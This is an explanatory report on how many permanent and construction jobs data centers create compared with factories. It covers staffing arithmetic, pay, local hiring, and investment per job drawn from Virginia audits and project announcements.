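# Data centers and factories as sources of local jobs

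## What counts as a job, and why data centers need few workers

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers, along with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Websites, email, card payments, video streaming and artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on data centers. A data center tends to look like a large warehouse, often with an electrical substation beside it. The industry was growing before the AI boom and is now growing much faster. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, and projects 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, or nearly 12%.

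A county or town considering a new site can offer land, permits, room on the local power grid and perhaps a tax break, and it wants to know what jobs it will get in return. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) describes the usual deal as hurried, bringing construction jobs and tax revenue but little lasting economic gain. Companies promise more than that. Josh Pitcock, a senior vice president at the cloud company Oracle, writes of "typically more than a thousand" workers per site in operation (Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*). John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told the Wall Street Journal that a finished data center rarely needs more than 100 to 200 workers, according to eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth*. Some of that gap is a real disagreement about staffing, but a good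 deal of it comes from what people choose to count.

### Hyperscale and colocation sites

Staffing depends partly on who owns the computers. Large cloud and AI companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build hyperscale data centers for their own computing. The owner of a colocation data center rents space to other firms and supplies electricity, cooling and security, while the tenants, often 20 or more, bring their own computers and have their own staff maintain them. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state's legislature, adds a shrinking category of enterprise data centers, which companies such as banks and insurers keep for their own use, usually inside an existing office or corporate campus.

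Colocation operators need staff to serve their tenants. *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026), an analysis by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts 11% of colocation operators' employees in on-premises sales and customer support, against 0.8% at hyperscale operators. Nearly 60% of the hyperscale companies' employees are engineers, who can work from a headquarters far from the servers. Revelio estimates that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale operators.

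That ratio doesn't show which type of site employs more people. A colocation campus typically covers about 100,000 square feet and a hyperscale one can exceed 2.5 million, so a hyperscale site with a tenth of the staffing density could still employ more people. The underlying densities also look too high. When Revelio Labs applies them to the 700-odd data centers under construction in the United States, it gets 700,000 to 2.5 million on-premises jobs, or roughly 1,000 to 3,500 per data center. Few other sources report staffing that high. Hyperscale sites may also do more than colocation sites for employment in the wider county. Bahar and Wright (2026) find that gains in information-sector employment are concentrated in counties with hyperscale operators.

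### Why computing needs little labor

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the request reaches the data center by fiber-optic cable, software assigns it to a server, and the server computes an answer and sends it back by cable. Nobody on site handles the request. If the number of questions doubles, the operator needs more servers and electricity, but doesn't need more workers to handle the requests.

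The equipment in a given space is also getting more powerful. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked operators how much power their most common type of server rack draws. The average passed 11 kilowatts in 2026, up from 9 a year earlier, though a small number of very dense new facilities account for most of the rise. A denser rack does more computing in the same floor space, and it doesn't obviously need more people to monitor it.

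Much of the monitoring can be done remotely, because sensors report temperatures, power draw and faults to screens that can be in the building or in another state. Operators have begun to use AI for some of this work, but cautiously. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, trust in AI was highest for lower-risk tasks, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting which part will fail. More than half of the operators surveyed had trouble finding qualified candidates for open jobs, so the sites still need people. A typical site has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that break down and need replacing, and it needs guards, technicians and electricians, some of them overnight.

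The resulting crew is small for the size of the building. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers, which look much the same from outside. A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) rightly calls a finished data center "deliberately low-labor".

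Oracle could expect a thousand workers per site mostly by building very large sites. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) mentions a proposed campus in Pennsylvania with up to 18 buildings and about 5 million square feet. At one worker per 5,000 square feet, it would employ 1,000 people, so Oracle's figure could be right for the biggest campuses. But it is still a forecast, as is Pitcock's figure of nearly 8,000 hires across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin, and it would be a poor guide to an ordinary project. The labor-market data firm Lightcast (2026), drawing on several economic reports, gives a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff. Such figures can be hard to compare because some may refer to a single building and others to a whole campus.

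In a factory, people unload materials, feed and run the production lines, fit parts, and inspect, pack and ship the products. Raising output often means adding a line or a shift, and each needs a crew. But robots can do much of the handling, and a highly automated factory may employ few people for its size and cost, so any comparison with a data center depends on the factory chosen. Quartz (2026) says only that data centers "may" create fewer permanent jobs per dollar than factories or office parks.

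A data center typically employs fewer people than a car plant that uses the same amount of electricity. According to JLARC, one of the smaller data centers recently built in Virginia can draw 18 megawatts (MW), about as much as a mid-sized car assembly plant. Virginia's data centers as a whole had a little over 8,000 workers in the 2023 fiscal year, including contractors, and used about 5,050 MW, an average of 1.6 workers per MW. At that rate, the 18 MW site would employ around 30 people, fewer than most car plants need to run a single shift.

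### What the word "job" covers

A permanent job is a job in running the facility after construction, whether the worker is on the operator's payroll or a contractor's. "Permanent" means that the post has no planned end, not that any one person's employment is guaranteed. The economists JLARC hired counted 4,400 direct operating jobs in Virginia's data centers, leaving out contractors who work there full time. JLARC's own staff included those contractors and counted more than 8,000.

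A construction job is a temporary job building or fitting out the facility. One data center building takes about 12 to 18 months to complete, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and a whole campus can take five years or more. Economists compare these jobs with permanent ones by counting job-years. A job-year is one person's full-time work for one year.

Readers can mistake job-years for people when someone shortens "job-years" to "jobs". IMPLAN, whose software many economic-impact studies use, gives the example of a construction company that employs 100 people on a project for five years. That is 500 job-years, five times the number of people employed. Sources also differ in how they count part-time and short-term work. A US government energy laboratory counts 2,080 hours of labor as one construction job, so an engineer who works full-time on a project for three months is a quarter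 of a job (NLR's *Interpreting JEDI Results*). IMPLAN counts a position of ten hours a week the same as one of forty, so the two methods can produce different job totals from the same payroll.

Direct jobs are those at the site. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as the firm that sells replacement pumps. Induced jobs are those that both groups of workers support with their spending, such as jobs in restaurants, shops and child care. For example, NLR estimates that a solar power plant with about 35 employees supports just over 100 jobs across the state once it is running. The ratio of the larger number to the smaller is called a multiplier, and much of the argument about data centers is about how large a multiplier is believable.

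Estimates of data center jobs in Virginia vary widely depending on these choices. The industry has 4,400 direct operating jobs, or 15,000 jobs when indirect and induced jobs are included. Including everything connected with construction raises the total to 74,000 a year, the figure in JLARC's summary. The consulting firm PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), which uses its own definitions and covers a later year, reports 49,000 direct jobs and 201,100 in total.

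All of these are gross figures, which include every job attached to the industry or project. A net figure includes only the jobs the area would not have had without it. If an electrician leaves the county hospital for a data center and the hospital can't find a replacement, the gross count goes up by one and the net count doesn't change. If a warehouse company would have taken the same land, a net count also subtracts the jobs it would have brought. NLR's *Limitations of JEDI Models* warns that its models leave out any activity that a project displaces. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid note that methods that do allow for displacement usually give smaller effects.

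### One project, three job figures

A hypothetical example illustrates the definitions. A company plans two data center buildings with a combined 500,000 square feet. Construction will take three years, with an average of 900 workers on site and 1,500 in the busiest month. When both buildings are open, 100 people will work there, 50 for the operator and 50 for contractors. A consultant estimates that construction will also support 2,000 job-years at suppliers and local businesses, and that the open data centers will support 200 jobs in addition to the 100 on site.

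| Headline | What it counts | How long the work lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "100 jobs" | Everyone who works at the finished site | As long as the site operates |
| "1,500 jobs" | Workers on site in the busiest month of construction | A few weeks or months at that level |
| "5,000 jobs" | 2,700 job-years of construction, 2,000 job-years elsewhere during construction, and 300 direct, indirect and induced jobs in one year of operation | Nearly all of it ends within three years |

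All of these figures are true, but the last is the most likely to mislead, because it is the sum of three years of building work and one year of operation, presented as "jobs". An opponent of the project could give a figure lower than 100 by counting only the 50 people on the operator's payroll. A careful economist might also subtract workers who left local employers that couldn't replace them. If 30 of the 100 were such workers, the net gain at the site would be 70.

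Measured in job-years, the permanent staff would do less work over 20 years (100 × 20 = 2,000) than went into construction (2,700). Opponents who mention only the 100 permanent jobs leave out more than half of the work on the site, and supporters who mention only the 1,500 construction jobs leave out that those jobs are temporary. George Mason University makes the same complaint about Virginia's debate, where quoting one figure and hiding the other misleads "in either direction".

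### Jobs per what?

A job count means little unless it is compared with what the community gives up. Four measures are commonly used for this comparison. Suppose the example project costs $2 billion, draws 100 MW, covers 200 acres and receives $100 million in tax breaks.

Investment per job is $20 million here. A town can use this ratio to estimate how many permanent jobs to expect from a large announced investment. It is a weak measure of local benefit because much of the money never reaches the area. JLARC found that 68% of data center investment in Virginia went to computing and mechanical equipment, mostly from companies outside the state, and about 20% to construction.

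Jobs per megawatt matter where the grid is short of capacity and a data center may take power that another employer could have used. The invented site has one permanent job per megawatt, compared with 1.6 in Virginia. Jobs per acre matter in the same way where land is short. The site has half a job per acre, compared with about 1.1 across the 7,200 acres that Virginia's data centers occupy. For a county with plenty of empty land and a crowded grid, jobs per megawatt matter much more than jobs per acre.

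The last yardstick, jobs per subsidy dollar, is meant to show whether the public is paying a sensible price for employment. It is also the easiest to distort, because it depends so heavily on which job figure is used. The $100 million in tax breaks comes to $1 million per job if only the 100 permanent jobs are counted, but $20,000 per job using the consultant's figure of 5,000.

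## Who works in a running data center

A data center runs day and night, so many of its permanent workers do shifts. They guard the gates, watch for alarms, look after the power and cooling equipment and replace broken computer parts. Workers at the same site often have different employers.

### The jobs on site

Guards check people in at gates and front desks, watch the cameras and patrol. Many work for a security contractor. Amazon advertises for security specialists who coordinate a contract guard force, and the specialist in a similar posting on AbilityLinks reports to an area security manager for the campus. A site like this can have many guards but very few security workers on the operator's payroll. But the data center company RagingWire told Security Magazine that it employed all its guards directly. It liked to hire people from the military or the police, and it expected them to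 deal with plumbing, parking and wildlife too.

Control-room staff watch the temperature and power readings and decide who to send when something goes wrong. Electricians and engineers maintain the transformers, batteries, backup generators, pumps and chillers. Operators want some of these people on site all night because failures are expensive. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 56% of operators with a recent damaging outage blamed power problems for it, and 71% put the cost of their worst outage at $100,000 or more. When a cloud company leases a hyperscale data center, the landlord may run the power, cooling and security, or the tenant may run everything, according to JLARC.

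Server technicians work on the computers themselves. Oracle's *Data Center Trainee*, an advertisement for 2026 jobs in Abilene, Texas, shows what the work involves. Trainees unpack and track equipment, install servers, replace faulty processors, drives and cables, and escort visiting repair crews. They have to lift 50 pounds, climb ladders and work nights, weekends and holidays. Oracle lists the same duties for the full-time job that follows the training.

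Network staff connect the servers to each other and the outside world. They can change many settings from another city, but someone has to be on site to plug in a cable. Cleaners keep dust away from the equipment, and they may work for the same contractor as the guards, since Allied Universal's *Data Center Security & Facility Services* offers both. Managers plan the shifts and are responsible for the site. When Oracle began recruiting for Abilene in 2025, Data Center Dynamics found openings for a senior operations manager, three site leads, a security manager and at least 35 technicians.

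| Role | Usual employer | Usual way in | What adds jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Security contractor | Short training; military or police experience helps | Gates and buildings |
| Control-room staff | Operator or landlord | Experience with the equipment | Separate campuses |
| Electrical and cooling staff | Operator, landlord or maintenance contractor | A skilled trade or an engineering degree | Megawatts |
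| Server technicians | Owner of the computers | High-school diploma and a few months' training, or IT experience | Servers |
| Network staff | Owner of the computers | Networking experience | Servers and cable links |
| Cleaners | Cleaning contractor | Training on the job | Floor area |
| Managers | Operator | Years in similar work | Campuses and total staff |

Data centers use contract workers for more than guarding and cleaning. Operators in Uptime Institute's *2024 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey* reported that their use of temporary and contract workers was growing most in junior and mid-level jobs.

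### How many people it takes to fill one post

An operator needs about 4.7 full-time workers to keep one post filled around the clock, if each works about 1,850 of the year's 8,760 hours. A full-time worker is paid for 2,080 hours a year. Oracle gives new staff in Abilene 13 days of vacation, 11 paid holidays and up to 72 hours of sick leave, which leaves between 1,816 and 1,888 working hours.

Longer shifts don't change the number of workers needed to cover a post around the clock. About seven in ten operators in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025) use shifts of eight to ten hours, and some use longer ones. With 12-hour shifts, the site has two crews a day instead of three, but the post must still be staffed for 8,760 hours a year, and each worker still works about 1,850 of them.

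The sum might work out as follows for a hypothetical site with two buildings, 14 round-the-clock posts and 15 daytime-only workers.

| Role | Round-the-clock posts | Day staff | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 5 | 0 | 24 |
| Control-room staff | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Electrical and cooling staff | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| Server technicians | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| Network staff | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaners | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Managers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
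| Total | 14 | 15 | 81 |

This site has 14 people present at three in the morning and 29 on a weekday morning. The other workers are off shift or on vacation, so a nearly empty parking lot is weak evidence that a data center employs almost nobody.

Guards make up the largest group, and their number depends little on how much computing the data center does. A British guarding company's web page, *Data Centre Security Guards*, summarizes an industry standard with four grades of data center. The top two grades have guards around the clock, and the highest also has guards on patrol. Each extra gate with one guard on duty at all hours creates almost five jobs, even if the data center adds no servers.

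Suppose the company puts up a third building inside the same fence. On every shift, it might need one more guard at the new front desk, one more electrical or cooling technician and two more server technicians, which makes four posts, or 19 jobs. The existing gate, control room and most of the managers can serve the new building too. If the company instead doubles the power use of its existing buildings by installing denser racks, it needs no more guards or cleaners. It might need one or two extra technicians per shift, which means five to ten jobs. So jobs per megawatt will tend to fall as sites get bigger and denser, even as total jobs rise.

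By the same arithmetic, JLARC's typical crew of 50 could fill at most ten round-the-clock posts, with two or three people left over for day work. That is a small staff but plausible for one building, especially if the building shares managers with its neighbors.

### What the jobs pay

The median data center technician in the United States earns $88,000 a year, according to Glassdoor figures in CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers*. Oracle offers its Abilene trainees $12.40 to $23.65 an hour, or about $25,800 to $49,200 a year. OpenAI advertises $86,400 to $228,000 for a network technician on the same campus, according to Inference Jobs' *Data Center Operations Jobs in Abilene, Texas, United States*.

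Average pay across a data center project is often lower than a technician's salary because the average includes guards and cleaners. Gizmodo reported that the companies in Abilene committed to at least 57 full-time jobs with average pay of $57,600. Project Jupiter is a campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle will run for OpenAI. Documents before the county commissioners projected salaries of $75,000 to $100,000 there, according to *Court filing appears to contradict Project Jupiter’s promised job figures* (Bowling, 2026).

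Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026) suggests pay is toward the lower end. It modeled 100 permanent data center jobs in Laredo, Texas, and its results imply average earnings of about $52,000 across all of them. Hiring is fairly cheap in Laredo, so this doesn't refute the higher salaries elsewhere. But county officials who are told to expect "$88,000 jobs" should ask whether that figure covers everyone at the site or only the technicians.

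Official occupation statistics don't show exactly who works in a running data center, because the federal list of occupations has no separate entry for data center technicians. Its categories can also be very broad. For example, Oracle's *Principal Data Center Commissioning Lead* (2026), an advertisement for a senior job testing new buildings, carries the label "Computer Occupations, All Other", which also covers many people who don't work in data centers.

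### Can local people get the jobs?

Most towns have people who could work as guards, cleaners or warehouse staff. Server technician jobs can be open to beginners too. Oracle asks its Abilene trainees for a high-school diploma and a vehicle, and invites applications from people who have worked in shops, hotels or construction. Completing the three-month program is meant to lead to a permanent job. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) describes a similar paid 12-week program that Oracle will start in 2027, which also requires no degree or data center experience.

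The industry doesn't usually recruit beginners like these, though. When Uptime Institute asked operators for their one or two largest sources of new staff, half named universities, 18% named high schools and 13% named trade schools. About a fifth of the respondents to this global survey were in the United States and Canada, so American operators may recruit differently.

Employers also struggle to find people who already know the work. Lightcast counted 27,650 postings worldwide for data center technicians and engineers in the six months to February 2026, up 23% on the previous six months. "Data centers" appeared as a skill in 32% of postings for these roles but in only 7% of the relevant workers' profiles. Lightcast suggests retraining people from neighboring occupations, such as telecom field technicians, systems support specialists and power distribution engineers. A city will have some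 of each, but a rural county may have hardly any. If the data center hires those few, the local phone company or electric utility will need to replace them.

Some of the jobs may be done from outside the county. According to Lightcast, 10.2% of postings for technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote jobs, up from 6.7% in 2022. On-site jobs are still far more common, but the shift toward remote work is bad for a town that wants local payroll.

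Electrical jobs and junior operating jobs are the hardest to fill, and 38% of operators in Uptime Institute's 2026 survey reported a skills gap in each. In the 2025 staffing survey, 57% of operators put junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover. Turnover creates more openings over the years than the headcount suggests, which helps local applicants, but it can also be a sign that the night shifts are hard to live with. Men hold most data center jobs. Nearly three-quarters of operators in the 2026 survey said women made up around 10% of their data center staff.

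Hiring locally earns companies goodwill. Mike Sicilia, Oracle's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company was "heavily hiring" people who live and work near its sites (Stan, 2026, *Oracle co-CEO says tech made a ‘classic mistake’ selling data centres*). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said companies like to hire locally but look further afield when they can't find the workers they need (Skinner, 2026, *How many jobs do data centers create?*).

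Few companies publish enough to show how often that happens. Doña Ana County attached a local hiring preference to Project Jupiter's public financing, but Searchlight New Mexico found that the project's first annual report had no data on where its workers came from. Those were all construction workers, since operations hadn't started. The state has also agreed to help pay for 95 new hires at the data center company STACK Infrastructure. D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*, links those jobs to Project Jupiter and asks whether local residents are getting them. To qualify for the money, a trainee must have lived in New Mexico for at least a year, which excludes commuters from El Paso, just over the Texas border, but not people who move from Albuquerque.

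### How the work compares with a factory's

A data center's workforce resembles a factory's maintenance, security and warehouse staff, without the production workers. Many production jobs take only days or weeks to learn, so a new factory can often hire many local people with little experience. A data center has fewer such jobs, and a larger share of its jobs require a trade or some technical training.

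Pay comparisons depend on the factory. Economic Development New Mexico's *$12 million approved to support more than 440 jobs this quarter* (2026) lists wages for new hires whose training the state subsidizes:

| Employer | Trainees | Average hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| STACK Infrastructure, data centers, Santa Teresa | 95 | $48 |
| Stampede Culinary Partners, prepared meat, Sunland Park | 71 | $16 |
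| Bueno Foods, tortillas and frozen food, Albuquerque | 37 | $19 |
| Boeing, aircraft and defense, Albuquerque | 28 | $65 |

The state doesn't list the trainees' occupations. "Trainee" here means a new hire, who may have years of experience. STACK's trainees earn at least twice as much as Oracle's in Abilene, so the two groups probably do different jobs.

The STACK jobs pay three times as much as those at the meat plant a few miles away. At these wages, a data center with 100 workers would have the same payroll as a food factory with 300. A county that mainly wants household income might be equally happy with either one, but a county with many unemployed people, most without technical training, would do better with the factory. A Boeing plant would pay more than the data center, but many of its jobs may be just as hard for unemployed locals to get.

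Lightcast's estimates for Laredo suggest that data center jobs are good but not exceptional. Including the effects on suppliers and local shops, Lightcast estimates that 100 data center jobs would bring $8.2 million in annual earnings, compared with $7.9 million for 100 jobs repairing commercial and industrial machinery and $5.0 million for 100 warehouse jobs. Lightcast sells the model behind these estimates but has no obvious reason to favor machinery repair. The comparison doesn't account for how much land or electricity each employer would need to create the jobs.

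### Does an AI site employ a thousand people?

Pitcock wrote in March 2026 that Oracle's AI data centers typically have more than a thousand people per site as operations begin and grow. That is 20 times the crew in JLARC's typical building. If 50 of the thousand worked only days, the other 950 could keep 200 people on site around the clock. On Oracle's eight-building campus in Abilene, that would mean 25 people in each building, even at night.

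Size explains much of that. The Abilene campus will have up to about 4 million square feet, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025), and would need 800 workers at Virginia's staffing level. Oracle expects denser staffing at its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with over 1,600 on-site jobs in 3.7 million square feet. That is one worker per 2,300 square feet, a little over twice the density in Virginia.

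AI could account for some of the difference. A dense AI building has more equipment to repair per square foot, and Uptime Institute says large AI facilities need more staff for major new projects. Some campuses also have their own power plants. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the developer Crusoe expected its Abilene jobs to include turbine operators, which a data center that buys its power from the grid doesn't need.

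AI sites, however, seem to have few workers relative to their electricity capacity. Permit applications for Project Jupiter included 2.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*. Even with 1,500 workers, the campus would have about half a job per megawatt, compared with 1.6 in Virginia. The comparison is rough because a site can have more generating capacity than it uses, but it suggests that AI campuses need more people mainly because they are so big.

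It also isn't clear who is in Oracle's count. The public estimate for Project Jupiter was about 750 permanent jobs when the county approved it in September 2025. Oracle's fact sheet from the same month listed more than 1,500 "onsite", and in January 2026 the company announced up to 1,500. By March the project's website listed "up to 1,500+ jobs onsite or in the County", which could include a supplier's staff or a waiter in Las Cruces. That same month, Oracle told a court that it anticipated at least 800 "direct operational jobs", as Bowling reported. "At least 800" and "up to 1,500" can both be true, so this may not be the retreat that a lawyer suing the county commissioners took it to be. In July Pitcock repeated the estimate of about 1,500 but said the county agreements require 775, so the county would be wise to plan on 775.

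The count may also include equipment installers. A large campus opens one building at a time, so a site can be in operation while crews are still fitting out half of it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centers with satellite images, found this at Abilene in the spring of 2026. People who start up new buildings often move on afterwards. The commissioning lead in Oracle's advertisement, for example, covers both Abilene and Shackelford County. But installation work recurs, because operators in Uptime Institute's survey replace their servers about every 41 months. At that rate, an eight-building campus would have a building due for new servers every five months or so. That might support a permanent local crew, or a traveling one that stays in a hotel for a few weeks. Pitcock doesn't say how many of the thousand would be installers.

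Headcounts from running data centers should settle the argument, but Pitcock gives none. Abilene had about 200 megawatts in operation in April 2026, which would mean about 320 workers at Virginia's rate. The city's development corporation had expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase. Project Jupiter's first annual report showed no permanent employees, which is reasonable for an unfinished site. Microsoft, which has run data centers in Texas for years, is a useful comparison. It employed 325 people across all of them, according to a 2024 company report cited by Advisor Perspectives, and expected to have 791 employees and contractors there by the end of 2026. By Oracle's estimate, one of its campuses will employ more people than all of Microsoft's Texas data centers combined.

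That could happen, given the size of the campuses, but no published payroll yet supports the word "typically." Doña Ana County should provide some of the first evidence, because Oracle reports its job numbers to the county every year and plans to start hiring permanent staff there in 2027.

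## Investment per permanent job: project announcements and state records

Few companies publish the payroll of a running data center, but almost all announce how much they plan to spend, and most say how many permanent jobs they expect. Investment per job is therefore simple to calculate, but the figure is easy to misuse, and at least one popular comparison with other industries is wrong.

### Announced projects

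Meta plans to invest more than $10 billion in a campus in El Paso, Texas, with more than 300 permanent jobs, according to its *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025, updated March 2026). That is about $33 million per job. Amazon plans to invest less per job. In Louisiana, it expects up to 750 direct jobs from $18 billion of spending on three campuses, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*. In Mississippi, it expects 2,000 jobs from $25 billion of spending at several sites, according to the governor's office's *Amazon continues Mississippi expansion* (2026).

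Small projects can have similar ratios. Ark Data Centers is spending $136 million to expand in Akron and Independence, Ohio, and has promised the state 10 full-time jobs, according to Axios' *Moreno calls on data center owner to reject $4.5M Ohio subsidy* (2026). Three other projects show more of the range: a very large Meta campus, in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*; an Amazon campus, in the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*; and new buildings near Columbus by the colocation company Cologix, in Signal Akron's *Ohio approves last data center exemption before moratorium*.

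Wilkins's *You'll Choke When You Hear How Many Full-Time Jobs* compared Ark with factories that cost about the same. One is a plant in Columbus, Nebraska, owned by the medical supplier Becton Dickinson. BD (2026) expects a $110 million expansion there to create about 120 jobs. Another is in Orangeburg County, where South Carolina Public Radio's *Global automotive manufacturers select Orangeburg County for first joint operating venture* (2025) reported nearly 400 jobs for $120 million. That plant will make ladder frames, which sit underneath trucks and SUVs, for Scout Motors, according to Expansion Solutions' *Investing $120 Million and Creating 392 New Jobs*. The same county is getting a candy factory with 1,000 jobs over ten years, according to the South Carolina governor's office's *Ferrara Candy Company selects Orangeburg County for first South Carolina operation* (2026).

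Bigger factories make a fairer comparison with Meta and Amazon. The figures for Hyundai's car plant near Savannah come from the Georgia Department of Economic Development's *Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America*. Axios' *Toyota opens massive North Carolina EV battery factory* (2025) covered the opening of Toyota's battery plant. Micron (2026) plans four chip factories in Clay, New York.

| Project | Type | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
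|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | Data center | Over $50 billion | About 1,000 | $50 million |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | Data center | Over $10 billion | Over 300 | $33 million |
| Amazon, Montgomery City, Missouri | Data center | $10 billion | 400 | $25 million |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | Data center | $18 billion | Up to 750 | $24 million |
| Ark, Akron and Independence, Ohio | Data center | $136 million | 10 | $13.6 million |
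| Cologix, near Columbus, Ohio | Data center | $1.17 billion | 90 | $13 million |
| Amazon, Mississippi | Data center | $25 billion | 2,000 | $12.5 million |
| Micron, Clay, New York | Chips | Over $100 billion | About 9,000 | $11 million |
| Toyota, Liberty, North Carolina | Batteries | $13.9 billion | 5,100 | $2.7 million |
| Becton Dickinson, Columbus, Nebraska | Syringes | $110 million | About 120 | $0.9 million |
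| Hyundai, Bryan County, Georgia | Cars | $7.59 billion | 8,500 | $0.9 million |
| Ferrara, Orangeburg County, South Carolina | Candy | $675 million | 1,000 | $0.7 million |
| Sodecia Aapico, Orangeburg County, South Carolina | Truck frames | $120 million | Up to 392 | $0.3 million |

At these rates, a county that attracts a $1 billion data center could expect between 20 and 80 permanent jobs. The same money would bring about 370 jobs at Toyota's rate and 1,100 at Hyundai's.

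Micron's planned chip plant in New York would bring only 90 permanent jobs per $1 billion invested, and it costs nearly as much per job as Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. The claim that factories create more jobs per dollar than data centers is therefore safe for cars, candy and syringes, but not for chips. Micron's first factory should open in 2030 and its fourth by 2045, and the site will reach 9,000 jobs only when all four are finished, according to TrendForce's *Micron to Break Ground on U.S.'s Largest Chip Plant in New York* (2026). Still, 9,000 jobs is 30 times what Meta expects in El Paso, and a region that wants a large employer may reasonably care more about that total than about jobs per dollar.

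Some of the table's entries are less certain than they appear. Hyundai later announced a $2.7 billion expansion, but its 3,000 hires are part of the original 8,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *10 hybrid and EV models, 3K jobs part of Hyundai's next phase* (2025). If the $2.7 billion is in addition to the original $7.59 billion, Hyundai's figure rises to $1.2 million per job. The table also leaves out companies that don't give a specific number of jobs. Skinner found that Google announced a $1.5 billion expansion in Alabama without saying how many operating jobs it would add, and that Microsoft expects "hundreds" at a 2-gigawatt campus in Pecos, Texas.

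### Expansions bring fewer jobs per dollar

Companies often enlarge data center projects after announcing them, and the number of jobs grows much more slowly than the spending. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized Data Center* describes Meta's Louisiana campus as a $10 billion project with at least 500 jobs. Meta has since raised its investment fivefold and doubled its job estimate. Three other campuses show a similar pattern.

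| Campus | First announcement | Investment per job | What the expansion added | Investment per added job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish | $10 billion, 500 jobs | $20 million | $40 billion, 500 jobs | $80 million |
| Meta, El Paso | $1.5 billion, 100 jobs | $15 million | $8.5 billion, 200 jobs | $43 million |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | $12 billion, 540 jobs | $22 million | $6 billion, 210 jobs | $29 million |
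| Amazon, Madison County, Mississippi | $10 billion, 1,000 jobs | $10 million | $11 billion, 700 jobs | $16 million |

Investment per job has probably risen partly because new buildings share staff with existing ones. Sharing can't explain all of the rise, because Amazon's addition in Louisiana is a separate campus in Shreveport that will need its own guards. Prices have also risen. A spokesman for Ohio's development department said the costs of building and equipping large sites had "largely increased", according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least $2.3 billion in sales tax breaks*. When a building costs more but needs the same crew, investment per job rises without making anyone in the county worse off.

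A county can't assume that jobs will grow in proportion to investment. A Richland Parish official who multiplied the original 500 jobs by five to match the larger investment would have expected 2,500, but Meta now says about 1,000.

### The Virginia study

*Artificial Jobs* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, compares investment with permanent jobs for data center projects across Virginia. It uses the state's public database of business announcements, which goes back to 1990, and includes projects in the federal industry category for data processing and hosting whose descriptions mention a data center.

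| Announcements | Jobs counted | Investment per data center job | Investment per job outside data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2025 | Direct | $13 million | $137,000 |
| 1998 to 2025 | Direct and secondary | $7.8 million | Not given |
| 2020 to 2025 | Direct | $54 million | $322,000 |

Secondary jobs are jobs the state expects at suppliers and other local businesses. Including them lowers the cost per job by less than half, so data centers still cost far more per job than nearly every factory in the project table.

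*New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, called for a full halt to new data center construction. Still, the industry's own numbers broadly support the group's long-run estimate of $13 million of investment per job. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, whose sponsors include Amazon, counted $203 billion of data center investment in the state through 2023 and 12,140 workers, which is an even higher $16.7 million per job.

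The $54 million figure for recent projects is less reliable. It is higher than any ratio in the project table, including Meta's in Richland Parish. The job totals in announcements may include only the operator's own employees, and contractors make up about half the crew at a typical Virginia data center. If the announcements left out all contractors, the true figure would be closer to $27 million, in line with Amazon's projects in Louisiana and Missouri.

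The claim that a data center job takes "nearly 100 times" as much investment as other jobs uses a figure of $137,000 per job for everything in the database outside data centers. That presumably includes offices and warehouses as well as factories, and offices need very little investment per job. For a county choosing between a data center and a factory, the relevant comparison is with factories. The $13 million invested per data center job is still about 15 times Hyundai's $0.9 million and about five times the figure for Toyota's battery plant.

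### How many people work in data centers nationally?

Food & Water Watch estimated that as few as 23,000 people held permanent data center jobs in the United States in 2024, about 0.01% of all employment. The group divided its estimate of 7,600 workers in Virginia by 0.33, because Virginia has about 33% of the country's data center capacity.

The Virginia figure is well supported because it is close to JLARC's separate count of just over 8,000. The national figure is less certain because it assumes that data centers everywhere have as few workers per megawatt as Virginia's, and Virginia has unusually many very large sites. A bank's server room in Ohio or a small colocation building in Denver probably needs more workers per megawatt, so 23,000 is best read as a minimum.

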